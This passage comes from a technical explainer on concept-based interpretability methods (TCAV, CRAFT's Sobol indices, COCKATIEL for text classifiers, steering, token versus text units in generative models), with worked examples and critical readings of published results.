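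The TCAV score uses only the sign of S, so a concept that raises the class score slightly on every image ranks above one that raises it a great deal on 80% of them. The sign is also unstable when S is close to zero. If a concept has no effect on an image, the estimated S will be slightly positive or slightly negative by chance. More example images bring the estimate closer to zero, but its sign remains random. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that the same analysis can give a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. They prove that the variance of the concept vector shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, while the variance of the TCAV score may not shrink. Schnoor and colleagues replace the count of 0 or 1 for each image with a smooth function of S, so that an S near zero counts as about one half.

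When **v** comes from a factorization, there are no random counterexamples to cause this variation, but the gradient can still mislead. Fel and colleagues argue in *CRAFT* that gradients are noisy, and that the noise grows the further the chosen layer is from the output. A gradient also describes only how the output responds to infinitesimal changes in the activation, which may differ from the concept's overall effect.

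*Cause and Effect* (2021) gives a counterexample. It trained an image classifier on pictures with captions written on them, and no picture of a dog had the caption "cat". The directional derivative from the "cat" caption to the class "dog" was still positive on every sample tested. That would give the caption a perfect TCAV score for "dog", though one would expect it to count against that class.

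### Sobol indices measure the effect of removing concepts

CRAFT measures a concept's importance without using gradients. It multiplies each of an input's coefficients by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation from the reduced coefficients, and runs the rest of the network on the result. It repeats this many times to estimate how much each concept contributes to the variation in the output.

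Let M₁, …, M_k be independent random masks, each uniform on [0, 1], and let ⊙ stand for multiplication entry by entry. The output is

Y = g((**u** ⊙ **M**)Vᵀ)

and the total Sobol index of concept *i* is

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | M₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

Here M₋ᵢ means all the masks except Mᵢ. To compute the numerator, we hold the other masks fixed, vary only Mᵢ, and measure the variance of Y. We then average this variance over all settings of the other masks.

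Suppose the output is Y = 2M₁ + M₂. A uniform mask has variance 1/12, so the first term contributes 4/12 to the variance of Y and the second contributes 1/12, for a total of 5/12. Dividing each contribution by the total gives indices of 0.8 and 0.2. The first concept's effect is twice as large as the second's, but its index is four times as large because variance grows with the square of the effect.

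Now let Y = M₁M₂, so that each concept matters only when the other is present. The variance of Y is 1/9 − 1/16 = 7/144. If M₂ is fixed, the variance from M₁ is M₂²/12, which averages 1/36, or 4/144, over M₂. The first index is therefore 4/7. By symmetry the second is also 4/7, so they add up to 8/7.

Each concept alone accounts for 3/7 of the variance, and the remaining 1/7 comes from the two acting together. The total index counts that 1/7 for both concepts, so the two indices sum to more than 1. Including the interaction in both helps us find every concept that matters, but we can't read the indices as shares of a whole.

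The index also doesn't show whether a concept raises or lowers the score. If Y = 2M₁ − M₂, the indices are again 0.8 and 0.2, even though the second concept now lowers the score. Because the masks are independent, they also create combinations of concepts that real images may rarely contain, such as a fire engine's wheels with almost none of its paint.

### Insertion and deletion curves

Deletion and insertion tests can compare the concept rankings that TCAV and Sobol indices produce. In a deletion test, we set the concept coefficients to zero one at a time, starting with the most important concept, and record the class score after each removal. If the ranking is good, the score falls quickly and the area under its curve is small. An insertion test starts with every coefficient at zero and restores them in the same order, so a good ranking makes the score rise quickly and the area large.

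Fel and colleagues ran both tests for *CRAFT* on 100,000 ImageNet images and repeated them with five random seeds. Sobol indices gave steeper curves than TCAV, both with NMF and with three other factorizations. This is good evidence that Sobol indices are better for ranking concepts by the effect of removing them. But the comparison somewhat favours Sobol indices, because their masks and the deletion test both shrink coefficients and rebuild the activation. TCAV instead measures the effect of adding a tiny amount of a concept.

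Both curves also describe the network's response to rebuilt activations. Bhusal and colleagues found that rebuilding sharply reduces accuracy for classes such as "Train", so the deletion curve for such a class starts from a model that often gives the wrong answer before we have removed anything. Researchers have still applied the test to text, including for COCKATIEL, an adaptation of CRAFT to text classifiers.

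### Why several methods are optimal in the last layer

Gradient times input is a simpler score that considers both the slope and the amount of a concept:

φᵢ = uᵢ · ∂g(**u**Vᵀ)/∂uᵢ

Gradient times input estimates how much the output would fall if we removed the concept, assuming that the slope stays the same as the concept's coefficient uᵢ falls to zero. Multiplying the gradient by uᵢ also keeps the score from depending on how NMF scales the concept vector. Doubling the vector's length and halving its coefficients leaves UVᵀ unchanged. This doubles the gradient but doesn't change gradient times input.

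In the penultimate layer of an image classifier, the slope really is constant. The network computes the logit by multiplying the activation by a weight vector **w** and adding a constant *b*, so

y = **u**Vᵀ**w** + b = b + u₁(**v₁** · **w**) + … + u_k(**v_k** · **w**)

Each concept contributes its own term, cᵢ = uᵢ(**vᵢ** · **w**), and removing the concept lowers the logit by exactly cᵢ.

In the fire-engine example, the wheel is **v₁** = (2, 1, 0) and the red paint is **v₂** = (0, 1, 2). If the weights are **w** = (0.5, 1, 1) and *b* is zero, one unit of wheel adds 2 to the logit and one unit of paint adds 3. Crop 4 contains two units of wheel and one of paint, so its logit is 4 + 3 = 7.

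| Score for crop 4 | Wheel | Red paint |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 3 |
| Gradient times input | 4 | 3 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| TCAV (over the whole class) | 1 | 1 |

The plain gradient ranks the paint first, but removing the wheel lowers the logit to 3, whereas removing the paint lowers it only to 4. TCAV cannot rank the concepts because the gradient in this layer is the same for every image, so each concept's TCAV score must be either 0 or 1.

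Fel and colleagues prove that four methods give the best possible deletion and insertion curves in the penultimate layer:

- **Gradient times input** gives cᵢ directly.
- **Integrated gradients** average the gradient along a path from zero to the actual coefficients before multiplying. The gradient is constant here, so the result is again cᵢ.
- **Occlusion** removes one concept at a time and records the fall in the output, which is cᵢ.
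- **RISE** averages the output over random masks that leave concept *i* intact. This gives half of cᵢ plus a number that is the same for every concept.

All four therefore rank the concepts by cᵢ. This ranking is optimal because the contributions are additive. For every *n*, removing the *n* concepts with the largest contributions lowers the logit the most, and inserting them raises it the most.

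The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, which ignores the amount of each concept, or the Sobol index, which ignores the sign of each contribution. Suppose crop 4 also contained a "foliage" concept that contributed −3.5. In a linear layer, the Sobol index is proportional to cᵢ², so it would rank foliage second, ahead of the paint. A deletion test that used this ranking would remove foliage second, which would raise the logit.

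"Optimal" here refers only to the ranking of a given set of concepts. The proof holds for any dictionary, so it doesn't show that the concepts are real or that UVᵀ is close to A. Still, it explains why the choice of score matters less near the output of an image classifier. When Fel and colleagues tested eight scores at four depths of a ResNet-50, the scores generally became more faithful towards the end of the network.

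Unlike TCAV, scores such as gradient times input can also be computed for a single image. Fel and colleagues used integrated gradients to find the most important concept in each image of a class. For "lemon", this was the texture of the peel in 90% of the images. The classifier was right on only 40% of the images where a pile of round yellow objects mattered most, a weakness that a class-wide score would not have shown.

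### Choosing a target for a generative model

A model that generates text has no fixed class to explain, so the researcher must choose which output to measure. In Interpreto's attribution tools, the user can pick a token from the generated text, and the tools use its logit by default. Poché and colleagues avoid probabilities because softmax, which converts logits into probabilities, makes each token's probability depend on every other token's logit.

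A concept can raise the target token's logit without making the model any more likely to choose that token, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Measuring the difference between two tokens' logits avoids this problem. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) points out that this difference equals the log-odds the model assigns between the tokens.

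If importance is measured as a concept's effect on the difference between two tokens' logits, it depends on which tokens are compared. For the prompt "The river burst its", suppose a "rivers" concept adds 3 to the logit of "bank", 2.5 to that of "dam" and nothing to that of "bubble". The concept's importance is 0.5 if we compare "bank" with "dam" and 3 if we compare "bank" with "bubble", and both values are correct.

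Much of the evidence about these choices comes from activation patching, in which researchers replace part of a model's activations with those from another input and see how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) generally recommends the logit difference, but warns that it can rise either because the right answer became more likely or because the wrong one became less likely. Probabilities are harder to interpret because adding 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

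The choice of output measure can even change which part of the text seems to matter more. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared how the last and middle tokens of a subject's name affect factual recall in GPT-2 XL. When random noise was used to disrupt the prompt, the last token had 1.74 times the effect of the middle ones as measured by probability, but only 0.77 times as measured by logit difference.

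Another option is to remove a concept and measure how much the whole next-token distribution changes. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) does this and also computes a score for a specific target. Measuring the whole distribution doesn't require choosing a token, but it shows only how much the prediction changed, not which tokens the concept made more likely.

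### Many positions and many layers

A concept in a generative model has a separate coefficient at every token. The usual approach is to compute a score at each position and add them up:

φᵢ = Σₜ uₜᵢ · ∂Y/∂uₜᵢ

Here *t* runs over the tokens and Y is the chosen target. In the sum, a positive effect at one token can cancel a negative effect at another, so a concept with a total near zero may still matter a great deal. Each generated token is also a new prediction with its own target. This helps explain why Poché and colleagues left out importance scores when they looked for concepts across a whole set of texts.

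The larger problem is that researchers usually take hidden states from the middle of the model, with many nonlinear layers still to come. The contributions then no longer sum to the output, and the optimality result doesn't apply. One reason is that attention uses a softmax to weight earlier tokens, and when nearly all the weight is on one token, small changes have little effect. *AtP* (2024) found that this saturation causes gradient-based scores to miss many components that matter.

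For example, suppose a module divides its attention between two tokens, and the first token's share is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), where *u* is the coefficient of some concept. At *u* = 6 the share is 0.998. Removing the concept would reduce it to 0.5, a fall of almost 0.5. But the slope at *u* = 6 is only about 0.0025, so gradient times input predicts a fall of 0.015, more than 30 times too small. Integrated gradients would get this case right because they also use the steeper slopes between 0 and 6. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) uses them to correct errors like this in models small enough for the extra computation to be practical.

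It is unclear how often such errors matter in practice. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) replaced whole hidden states and found that 90% of the effect remained when the attention weights were frozen, which suggests that saturated attention is often a minor factor. But it also notes that Sharkey and colleagues listed the accuracy of gradient-based estimates as an open problem in 2025. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) uses gradients to score every component, flags the scores that look unreliable, and corrects only those with a more compute-intensive calculation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats high scores as a shortlist to check with direct interventions.

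### Keeping the reconstruction error

A dictionary never rebuilds a hidden state perfectly. If the hidden state is **a** = **u**Vᵀ + **e**, then running the model on **u**Vᵀ alone removes the error **e**, and later layers may amplify the difference. The importance scores then measure each concept's effect on the output of a degraded model rather than the original.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* keeps **e** as a separate term and scores it alongside the concepts. A large score for the error is a useful warning, since it means the output depends on something the dictionary has missed. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* achieves a similar result by replacing the hidden state with

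**ã** = **a** + **u**Vᵀ − stop(**u**Vᵀ)

where "stop" tells the software to treat a quantity as a constant when it computes gradients. The last two terms cancel, so the model runs on exactly its original activations. The gradient can still reach the coefficients through the middle term. To test a removal, one can subtract uᵢ**vᵢ** from the original hidden state in the same spirit, rather than rebuild the state from the remaining concepts.

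### Steering as a causal test

Researchers who study generative models often use steering instead of importance scores, or in addition to them. They add a multiple of the concept vector to the hidden states while the model writes:

**a** → **a** + α**v**

If a concept is labelled "rivers", the generated text should be more about rivers as α increases. Wenkmann and Garreau note that researchers have used such vectors to guide the content of generated text and to control traits such as honesty and sentiment. Steering with these vectors is also a common way to test Semi-NMF concepts in language models.

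Steering avoids several of the problems above. It needs no target token, because the researcher can read the text and judge whether it fits the label. It runs all the later layers instead of approximating them with a gradient. It also adds the concept vector to the original hidden state, which keeps the part that the concepts fail to reconstruct. Steering is a causal test, because the researcher changes only the concept and observes the result. To show that the effect is specific to the concept, the researcher should compare the steered text with unsteered text and with text steered by other vectors of the same length, because any large enough change can disrupt the text.

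However, steering measures the effect of adding a concept, while a removal-based importance score measures how much the concept contributed to an output the model already produced. Either can be large when the other is small. Crop 1 of the fire engine contains no red paint, so the paint has zero importance for that crop, but adding one unit of it would raise the logit by 3. In the attention example, removing the concept changes the share by almost 0.5, but adding more of it can raise the share by at most 0.002, so a steering test would suggest that the concept has almost no effect.

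TCAV is closer to steering than to removal, because its directional derivative measures the effect of steering with an extremely small α on the class score instead of on generated text.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) notes that researchers typically intervene on SAE features at high strengths. Such a strong intervention may move the hidden state far from anything the model normally produces, so a change in the output shows that the vector can control the text, but not that the model relies on it when writing normally. Testing that would require removing the concept from the hidden states on ordinary text where it is active and checking whether the model's predictions change.

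## How was CRAFT carried over to text classifiers?

Text classifiers are the easiest language models to try CRAFT on, because they most resemble image classifiers. *COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) adapted CRAFT to them directly. It kept the factorization and the importance score, and replaced or dropped the parts that depend on images. Agustin Picard and Thomas Fel worked on both CRAFT and *COCKATIEL*.

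| Step | CRAFT | COCKATIEL |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Images the model assigns to the class | Texts the model assigns to the class |
| Pieces | Random crops, enlarged to full size | Whole texts, sentences of at least six words, or clauses |
| One vector per piece | Average over the grid of activations | Hidden layer of the classification head |
| Dictionary | NMF | NMF |
| Importance | Total Sobol index | Total Sobol index |
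| Location of a concept | Heatmap, using implicit differentiation | Removal of one word or clause at a time |
| Concepts that make no sense | Second factorization at an earlier layer | No equivalent |

The experiments mainly use RoBERTa, a later version of BERT. A small network called the classification head turns the classification token's last hidden state into class scores. COCKATIEL factorizes the activations of the head's single hidden layer, after an added ReLU makes them non-negative. Each excerpt therefore gives one row of A without pooling. As a rule of thumb, Jourdan and colleagues treat a concept as present in an excerpt if the excerpt's coefficient is in the top 10% for that concept.

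### How long should an excerpt be?

An excerpt has to be long enough to express an idea but short enough to express only one. Jourdan and colleagues consider the three kinds of excerpt in the table and reject pieces of one or two words, because their meaning is usually too unfocused to explain anything. In a beer review, for example, "light" could describe the colour, the body or the alcohol content, and a classifier can't determine which from the word alone. They set the six-word minimum because the beer reviews contain many very short, simple sentences. In the published results, the concepts come from whole texts and sentences, and clauses are used only in the later step that locates a concept within a sentence.

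The length also affects how well NMF separates the concepts. As the fire-engine example showed, NMF may need some rows of A that contain one part without the others. A full film review often discusses the acting, the plot and the jokes together, so its vector mixes all three, while a single sentence is more likely to cover one. This fits the paper's advice to use whole texts to capture the mood of a review and sentences to find simpler concepts.

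Cutting up text is harder to justify than cropping images, however. Fel and colleagues could point out that image classifiers are usually trained on crops, but a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on whole reviews has not been fine-tuned on excerpts. A sentence such as "It never recovers after that" also loses the referent of "It" when the model processes it alone. Interpreto's *Cockatiel*, a maintained implementation of the method, can instead run the model on the whole text and average the token activations within each sentence. This keeps the context, but each sentence's vector may then also carry information from neighbouring sentences.

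COCKATIEL takes excerpts for the positive class, for example, from reviews that the model labels positive. These reviews can include complaints, so the dictionary for that class may contain concepts that lower the positive score. A Sobol index would not show that these concepts lower the score.

### Finding the words behind a concept

To see which words in a sentence express a concept, COCKATIEL uses occlusion. It removes one word, runs the altered sentence through the model, and measures how far the concept's coefficient falls. Let **a** be the activation for a sentence *x*, and **vₖ** the vector for concept *k*. The coefficient is the non-negative number that best rebuilds **a** from that concept alone:

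uₖ(x) = argmin ½‖**a** − u**vₖ**ᵀ‖² over u ≥ 0 = max(0, **a** · **vₖ** / ‖**vₖ**‖²)

The score of word *j* for concept *k* is then

φ(k, j) = uₖ(x) − uₖ(x without word j)

A positive score means that the word strengthens the concept, and a negative score means that the word weakens it.

For example, take the sentence "This funny film has superb acting" and two concepts, comedy with **v₁** = (2, 1, 0) and technical quality with **v₂** = (0, 1, 2). Suppose the full sentence gives the activation (2, 2, 2), and removing a word changes it as follows:

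| Word removed | Activation | Comedy coefficient | Quality coefficient | Score for comedy | Score for quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 2, 2) | 1.20 | 1.20 | | |
| funny | (0.4, 1.2, 2) | 0.40 | 1.04 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| superb | (2, 1.4, 0.8) | 1.08 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| acting | (2, 1.7, 1.4) | 1.14 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

COCKATIEL colours each word by its highest-scoring concept, with a darker shade for a higher score. Here "funny" would get the comedy colour, and "superb" and "acting" would get the quality colour, with "superb" darker.

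"Funny" also gets a small score for quality because the formula fits each concept separately. Both concept vectors include the second neuron, so a change in that neuron affects both coefficients. If we fitted the two concepts together, as CRAFT does for a new image, "funny" would score 0.8 for comedy and zero for quality. The published formula can therefore give a word a score for an unrelated concept, and this error grows as the concept vectors overlap more.

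Occlusion can also underrate words with similar meanings. In "a hilarious, very funny film", removing either adjective leaves the other, so both may get low scores even though the comedy concept depends on them. Removing a whole clause avoids this but shows less precisely which words matter. Jourdan and colleagues suggest trying different combinations of excerpt and occlusion units for each dataset. They also replace the removed word with a zero. The resulting gap in the sentence may create artefacts, much as the grey filling does in ACE.

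### Why not use the attention layers?

CRAFT produces its heatmaps by tracing a concept back through the network with gradients. In a transformer, the gradients would pass through the attention layers, which Jourdan and colleagues wanted to avoid. They cite earlier research showing that attention weights are unreliable as explanations, because different weights can produce the same prediction and a model can be trained to display misleading ones.

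This is a good argument against reading attention weights as explanations, but it doesn't apply very well to CRAFT's heatmaps. They use the derivative of a coefficient with respect to the input, which is well defined even if several sets of attention weights would give the same output. Occlusion treats the layers as a black box, but it doesn't bypass attention, since every altered sentence still passes through all of them.

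Their other, stronger argument is that occlusion was more faithful to the model than four gradient-based methods and a Sobol-index method in an earlier comparison on BERT and LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text in sequence. Occlusion also takes little compute for short excerpts, since a 20-word sentence needs only 21 runs of the model.

### Do the concepts match what people see in beer reviews?

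The main test of whether the concepts make sense uses a collection of beer reviews with ratings for appearance, aroma, palate, taste and the beer overall. In 994 of the reviews, people also marked which sentences discuss which aspect. Jourdan and colleagues trained RoBERTa to predict only whether the overall rating was above 3, then checked whether any of COCKATIEL's concepts picked out the passages about each of the other four aspects.

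They measured the match with an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of selected text that concerns the aspect) and recall (the share of text about the aspect that the concept selects). The closest competitor was ConRAT, a model with built-in explanations from Antognini and Faltings's *Rationalization through Concepts* (2021). ConRAT selects several short excerpts from a review, one per concept, decides which concepts are present, and adds up their effects to make its prediction. Like COCKATIEL's classifier, it learns only from the overall rating, whereas the other models in the comparison were trained separately on the ratings for each aspect.

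| F1 score (%) | Appearance | Aroma | Palate | Taste | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConRAT, 10-word excerpts | 34.8 | 22.7 | 17.3 | 20.3 | 23.8 |
| ConRAT, 20-word excerpts | 55.3 | 33.6 | 32.3 | 42.4 | 40.9 |
| COCKATIEL, 10 concepts | 59.7 | 38.9 | 32.5 | 50.9 | 45.5 |
| COCKATIEL, 20 concepts | 69.4 | 37.7 | 32.4 | 48.4 | 47.0 |

COCKATIEL's average of 47.0 is higher than ConRAT's best of 40.9, but over half of the advantage comes from appearance, and the two are level on palate. COCKATIEL's lead comes from recall, at 58.4% against 39.7%. With 20 concepts, its average precision is 40.6%, lower than ConRAT's 43.8% with 20-word excerpts, which contradicts Jourdan and colleagues' claim that their method also wins on precision.

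The comparison is also less direct than it looks in the paper, which groups the results under "l = 10" and "l = 20". For COCKATIEL, l is the number of concepts, but for ConRAT it is the number of words in each excerpt. Antognini and Faltings used ten concepts for both excerpt lengths and kept the five that overlapped least.

This makes the large gap at "10" misleading. Precision times the number of words selected equals recall times the number of words annotated, because both give the number of correctly selected words. For taste, ConRAT's ten-word excerpts had a precision of 45.3% and a recall of 13.1%, which implies that the annotated passages average about 35 words, if ConRAT selects an excerpt from every review. Even a perfect ten-word excerpt would then have a recall of only 29%. COCKATIEL has no such limit because it can select whole sentences. Leaving out the "overall" aspect also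 hurts ConRAT, which scored 60.7 on it with 20-word excerpts, compared with an average of 44.9 over all five aspects.

A bigger problem is that Jourdan and colleagues used the annotated reviews to choose the concept with the highest F1 score for each aspect, and then reported that score. This shows that the dictionary contains a matching concept, but not that a user would find it. A user has no annotations and would have to recognize the aroma concept among 20 candidates. Choosing the best of many concepts also inflates the score somewhat, and the results include no chance level, so we can't tell by how much. Antognini and Faltings also matched concepts to aspects by hand, but they had only five concepts to match to five aspects.

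Jourdan and colleagues acknowledge that the test also does not measure how much each concept matters to the classifier. A chosen concept could match the passages about aroma very well and have almost no effect on the predicted rating.

The classifier that COCKATIEL explains was also more accurate than ConRAT, at 95.2% against 91.4%. This gap is little evidence of how good the explanations are, because COCKATIEL explains an existing model, RoBERTa, whereas ConRAT uses a much older kind of recurrent network with fixed word vectors. The tasks also differ slightly, because Antognini and Faltings left out reviews with ratings between 2 and 3. The gap does illustrate a practical advantage of the CRAFT approach, which can explain a good model without replacing it with a weaker one.

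### Does the classifier use the concepts?

Jourdan and colleagues tested their estimates of concept importance on IMDB, a set of 50,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. They ran deletion and insertion tests on ten sets of 10,000 reviews. Ordering the concepts by their Sobol indices gave better curves than random order and much better curves than reverse order.

The ranking is therefore informative, but the test is easy to pass. Only one linear layer follows the activations that COCKATIEL factorizes, so almost any sensible score should beat a random order, regardless of which dictionary is used. The experiment also doesn't compare NMF with other ways of finding concepts.

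Three concepts dominated each class. Jourdan and colleagues named the positive ones "the favorite movie", "technically good/interesting movie" and "good comedy or family movie", and the negative ones "the worst movie", "middling movie" and "boring movie". These are easy to understand, but "the worst movie" nearly restates the negative label. This may be because the concepts were extracted so near the output, without CRAFT's option of splitting a concept at an earlier layer.

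The paper also applies the method to an LSTM trained from scratch on the same reviews. The LSTM had only one important concept per class, roughly positive language for one and negative language for the other. The paper takes this as evidence that the LSTM represents the task in a more basic way than RoBERTa. That is plausible, especially as the LSTM's vocabulary had only about 1,000 entries. But the LSTM's examples come from a dictionary of five concepts and RoBERTa's from one of 20, and a smaller dictionary could also produce broader concepts.

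The paper also suggests that poor explanations are to be expected from a poor model. Poché and colleagues, who include Jourdan, more cautiously note that a concept nobody can interpret may come from a bad model, a bad dictionary or a bad interpretation, and that researchers lack a way to tell which.

### Limits, and a later test with people

Jourdan and colleagues named the concepts themselves after looking at the highlighted words, and they acknowledge that another person might choose different names. They suggest that topic modelling, which finds themes in a collection of texts, could make the naming less subjective. They chose the excerpt lengths by trial and expect the best length to depend on the dataset, the model and the number of concepts. They left others to test whether the explanations help people predict the model's output.

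The method is also restricted to classifiers. It uses the predicted class to choose which texts to factorize, represents each excerpt as one vector, and measures importance by the effect on one class score. None of these steps carries over directly to a model that generates text.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the missing test with people in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*. They used COCKATIEL as a baseline for their own method, ECO-Concept, with 20 concepts on each of seven datasets. In an intruder test with four options, where chance accuracy is 25%, participants found the intruder among COCKATIEL's concepts from 63% of the time on beer reviews to 85% on Twitter posts.

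Sun and colleagues also asked participants to predict the classifier's output on the two datasets that people found hardest:

| Explanation | Beer reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 70.8% |
| COCKATIEL | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 86.7% |

These gains are large, but the test is easier than the one Fel and colleagues used for CRAFT, because participants could see the explanation of the prediction they were guessing. An explanation that highlights "dull and watery" nearly gives away the answer. The result shows that COCKATIEL's explanations point clearly to the predicted class, but not that people learned how the classifier would treat a new review. On beer reviews, participants were less confident with COCKATIEL's explanations than with none, even though they were right more often.

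A language model rated only 35% to 65% of the same concepts as having a clear meaning, depending on the dataset. IMDB and a set of scientific citations tied for the lowest figure, 35%, though people had found the intruder 83% of the time on IMDB. It seems that people can often tell which text doesn't belong even when the group has no theme that is easy to name. Both results come from researchers with a competing method, but they are a useful correction to COCKATIEL's own examples, which show only the three most important concepts for each class.

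### Later versions

ECO-Concept trains a new classifier instead of explaining a finished one as CRAFT does, so it helps only when the user is free to replace the model. The classifier has to make its prediction from 20 concepts, and training penalizes concepts that a language model cannot describe. On all seven datasets, participants found intruders more often with ECO-Concept's concepts than with COCKATIEL's.

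*L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues*, a doctoral thesis (Jourdan, 2024), develops TaCo from COCKATIEL and uses concepts to change a classifier's behaviour. The classifier predicts a person's occupation from a short biography, and TaCo aims to stop it from using gender. TaCo factorizes the vector of the classification token with singular value decomposition (SVD), a close relative of PCA that accepts negative values and gives perpendicular concepts. It then uses Sobol indices to measure how much each concept matters for predicting gender and for predicting occupation, removes the concepts most tied to gender, and trains a new final classifier.

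Jourdan argues that because the concepts are perpendicular, removing one also removes the information it contains. This seems too strong, because perpendicular directions can still carry overlapping information. Someone's gender might affect two directions, so removing one would leave gender information in the other. Jourdan also warns that the concepts may not separate gender from occupation at all, in which case removing information about one would damage information about the other.

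Poché and colleagues' current pipeline for classifiers uses Semi-NMF, which removes the need for an added ReLU. It also replaces hand labelling with a language model and Sobol indices with gradients. Interpreto's version of COCKATIEL still uses NMF and rejects negative activations unless the user chooses to set them to zero. The library can score how important each word is to a prediction, but as of the 2025 paper it could not yet do so for a concept, so COCKATIEL's word-by-word colouring was still a planned feature.

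## What changes when the unit is a token and not an image patch?

A generative model has no classification head to supply the one vector per excerpt that COCKATIEL uses, so the simplest way to apply CRAFT to it is to make each token's hidden state a row of A, as each crop's activation is for an image classifier. But a token's hidden state is a poor counterpart to a crop's activation because it carries information from the surrounding text, and feeding the model the token alone gives a different vector. The image classifier processes each crop alone, so the activation contains information only about that crop.

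### One word in two sentences

After a few layers, the hidden state for "bank" may represent the side of a river in "The river burst its bank" and a business in "The fraud ruined the bank". *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) reports that attention and the deeper layers both help to distinguish a word's different meanings.

If we cut out the word "bank" and feed it to the model alone, as CRAFT does with a crop, both sentences give the same input. The hidden states are then identical at every layer, and the difference between the two uses of "bank" is lost. A crop of a fire engine's wheel also loses its surroundings, but it still shows a wheel. This loss of meaning is one reason COCKATIEL uses sentences and clauses as excerpts rather than single words.

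If we run the whole sentence through the model and take the hidden state at "bank", we keep the word's meaning in context, but that row of the activation matrix no longer describes "bank" alone. A "rivers" concept might have a high coefficient on "bank" because of a word three positions earlier.

Rows from the same text also overlap heavily. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) assumes that each token's vector combines content specific to the token with high-level content, such as the speaker's intent, that stays about the same throughout the text. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) measured the overlap in two language models by reconstructing each hidden state from those of earlier tokens. With 500 earlier tokens, the reconstruction accounted for up to 80% of the variance. Some of that would happen by chance, since 500 vectors span a large space. Still, the thousands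 of rows from 100 news articles are far from independent.

### What early tokens leave out

Most generative models use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. "The bank collapsed after the flood" and "The bank collapsed after the fraud" are identical up to "bank", so the hidden state of "bank" is the same in both sentences at every layer, and no dictionary can separate the two meanings at that token. BERT and RoBERTa have no causal mask, so their hidden state for "bank" can include information from "flood".

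Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, studied how this affects vectors for whole sentences. One of their examples compares "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" with "She loves summer for the warm evenings". The first three words have identical vectors in both, so averaging over all the tokens makes the sentences look too similar. They instead feed the model the text twice and average only over the second copy, whose tokens can attend to all of the first. Without any fine-tuning, this improved scores on a standard text-embedding benchmark by over 9%. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) applies the same method to tasks that label each token.

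Repetition is less suitable for explaining a model, because the hidden states come from repeated text and may differ from the ones the model computes in normal use.

Early tokens also tend to hold less information than later ones. Lubana and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states at each position (roughly, the number of independent directions needed to describe them) and found that it rose steadily along the text. A method that allows the same number of active concepts at every token may therefore describe late tokens less completely than early ones.

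The first position is an extreme case. In *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026) examined 25 SAE features that an existing method selects to defend against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). They found that 21 were active almost exclusively on the prompt's first token. Position can also mislead when researchers feed excerpts to the model separately, because a sentence from the end of a review then starts at position one.

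### One vector per text or one per token?

Suppose the "rivers" concept has coefficients of 0, 3, 1, 0 and 2 on the five tokens of "The river burst its bank". The average is 1.2, the last value is 2 and the highest is 3. If 45 tokens about insurance follow, all with a coefficient of zero, the average falls to 0.12 and the last value to 0, while the highest is still 3. Whether the text seems to contain the concept depends on which of these numbers we use.

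In a fine-tuned classifier, the classification token is a natural choice because the prediction depends on its vector. Poché and colleagues recommend it for classifiers and individual tokens for generative models. But the vector doesn't show which words a concept came from, so COCKATIEL needs its occlusion step. The vector may also lack information from the text that doesn't help to choose a class.

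The closest equivalent in a generative model is the last token, the only one that can draw on the whole text. However, its hidden state also has to help predict the next token, so it can depend heavily on how the text ends. Springer and colleagues used a model's vectors to decide which of two sentences was closer in meaning to a third. The last token's vector did well on the original sentences but poorly when they added one random token to the end of each.

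The hidden states at some earlier tokens may also be good summaries. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) cites previous findings that the hidden state at a full stop summarizes the preceding sentence, and that information about a multi-token name gathers at its last token.

Averaging avoids relying on one position. Der and colleagues compare it to a low-pass filter, because it largely cancels out details that vary from token to token and keeps properties that persist, such as topic and tone. They trained one SAE on single tokens and another on averages over whole turns of a conversation. In one turn, the model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The SAE trained on averages had active features for incorrect answers to number puzzles, while the token SAE's strongest features included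 ones for digits and numerical reasoning but none for the mistake. Der and colleagues picked these examples by hand to illustrate the contrast, so they don't show how often it occurs.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, give more systematic evidence. They trained SAEs on averages over passages of 32 to 512 tokens, and fed each passage to the model separately, much as CRAFT does with crops. They sampled 1,000 features from each dictionary and checked whether the texts that most strongly activated each feature shared a meaning that no simple surface pattern could explain. This was true of 34.8% of the features trained on averages and 17.2% of those trained on single tokens.

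Averaging token vectors removes the location of a concept and can hide one that appears only briefly. The dictionary also has to be trained on the kind of vector it is applied to. When Der and colleagues applied their token SAE to averages, its relative squared error was 0.355, compared with 0.097 for the SAE trained on averages. When they applied the SAE trained on averages to single tokens, the error was 1.80, which is worse than the error of 1 from rebuilding every vector as zero.

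Treating each token as a separate unit preserves its location in the text and keeps the vectors that later layers receive. But it fills the dictionary with details about individual words.

### Common words and word pieces

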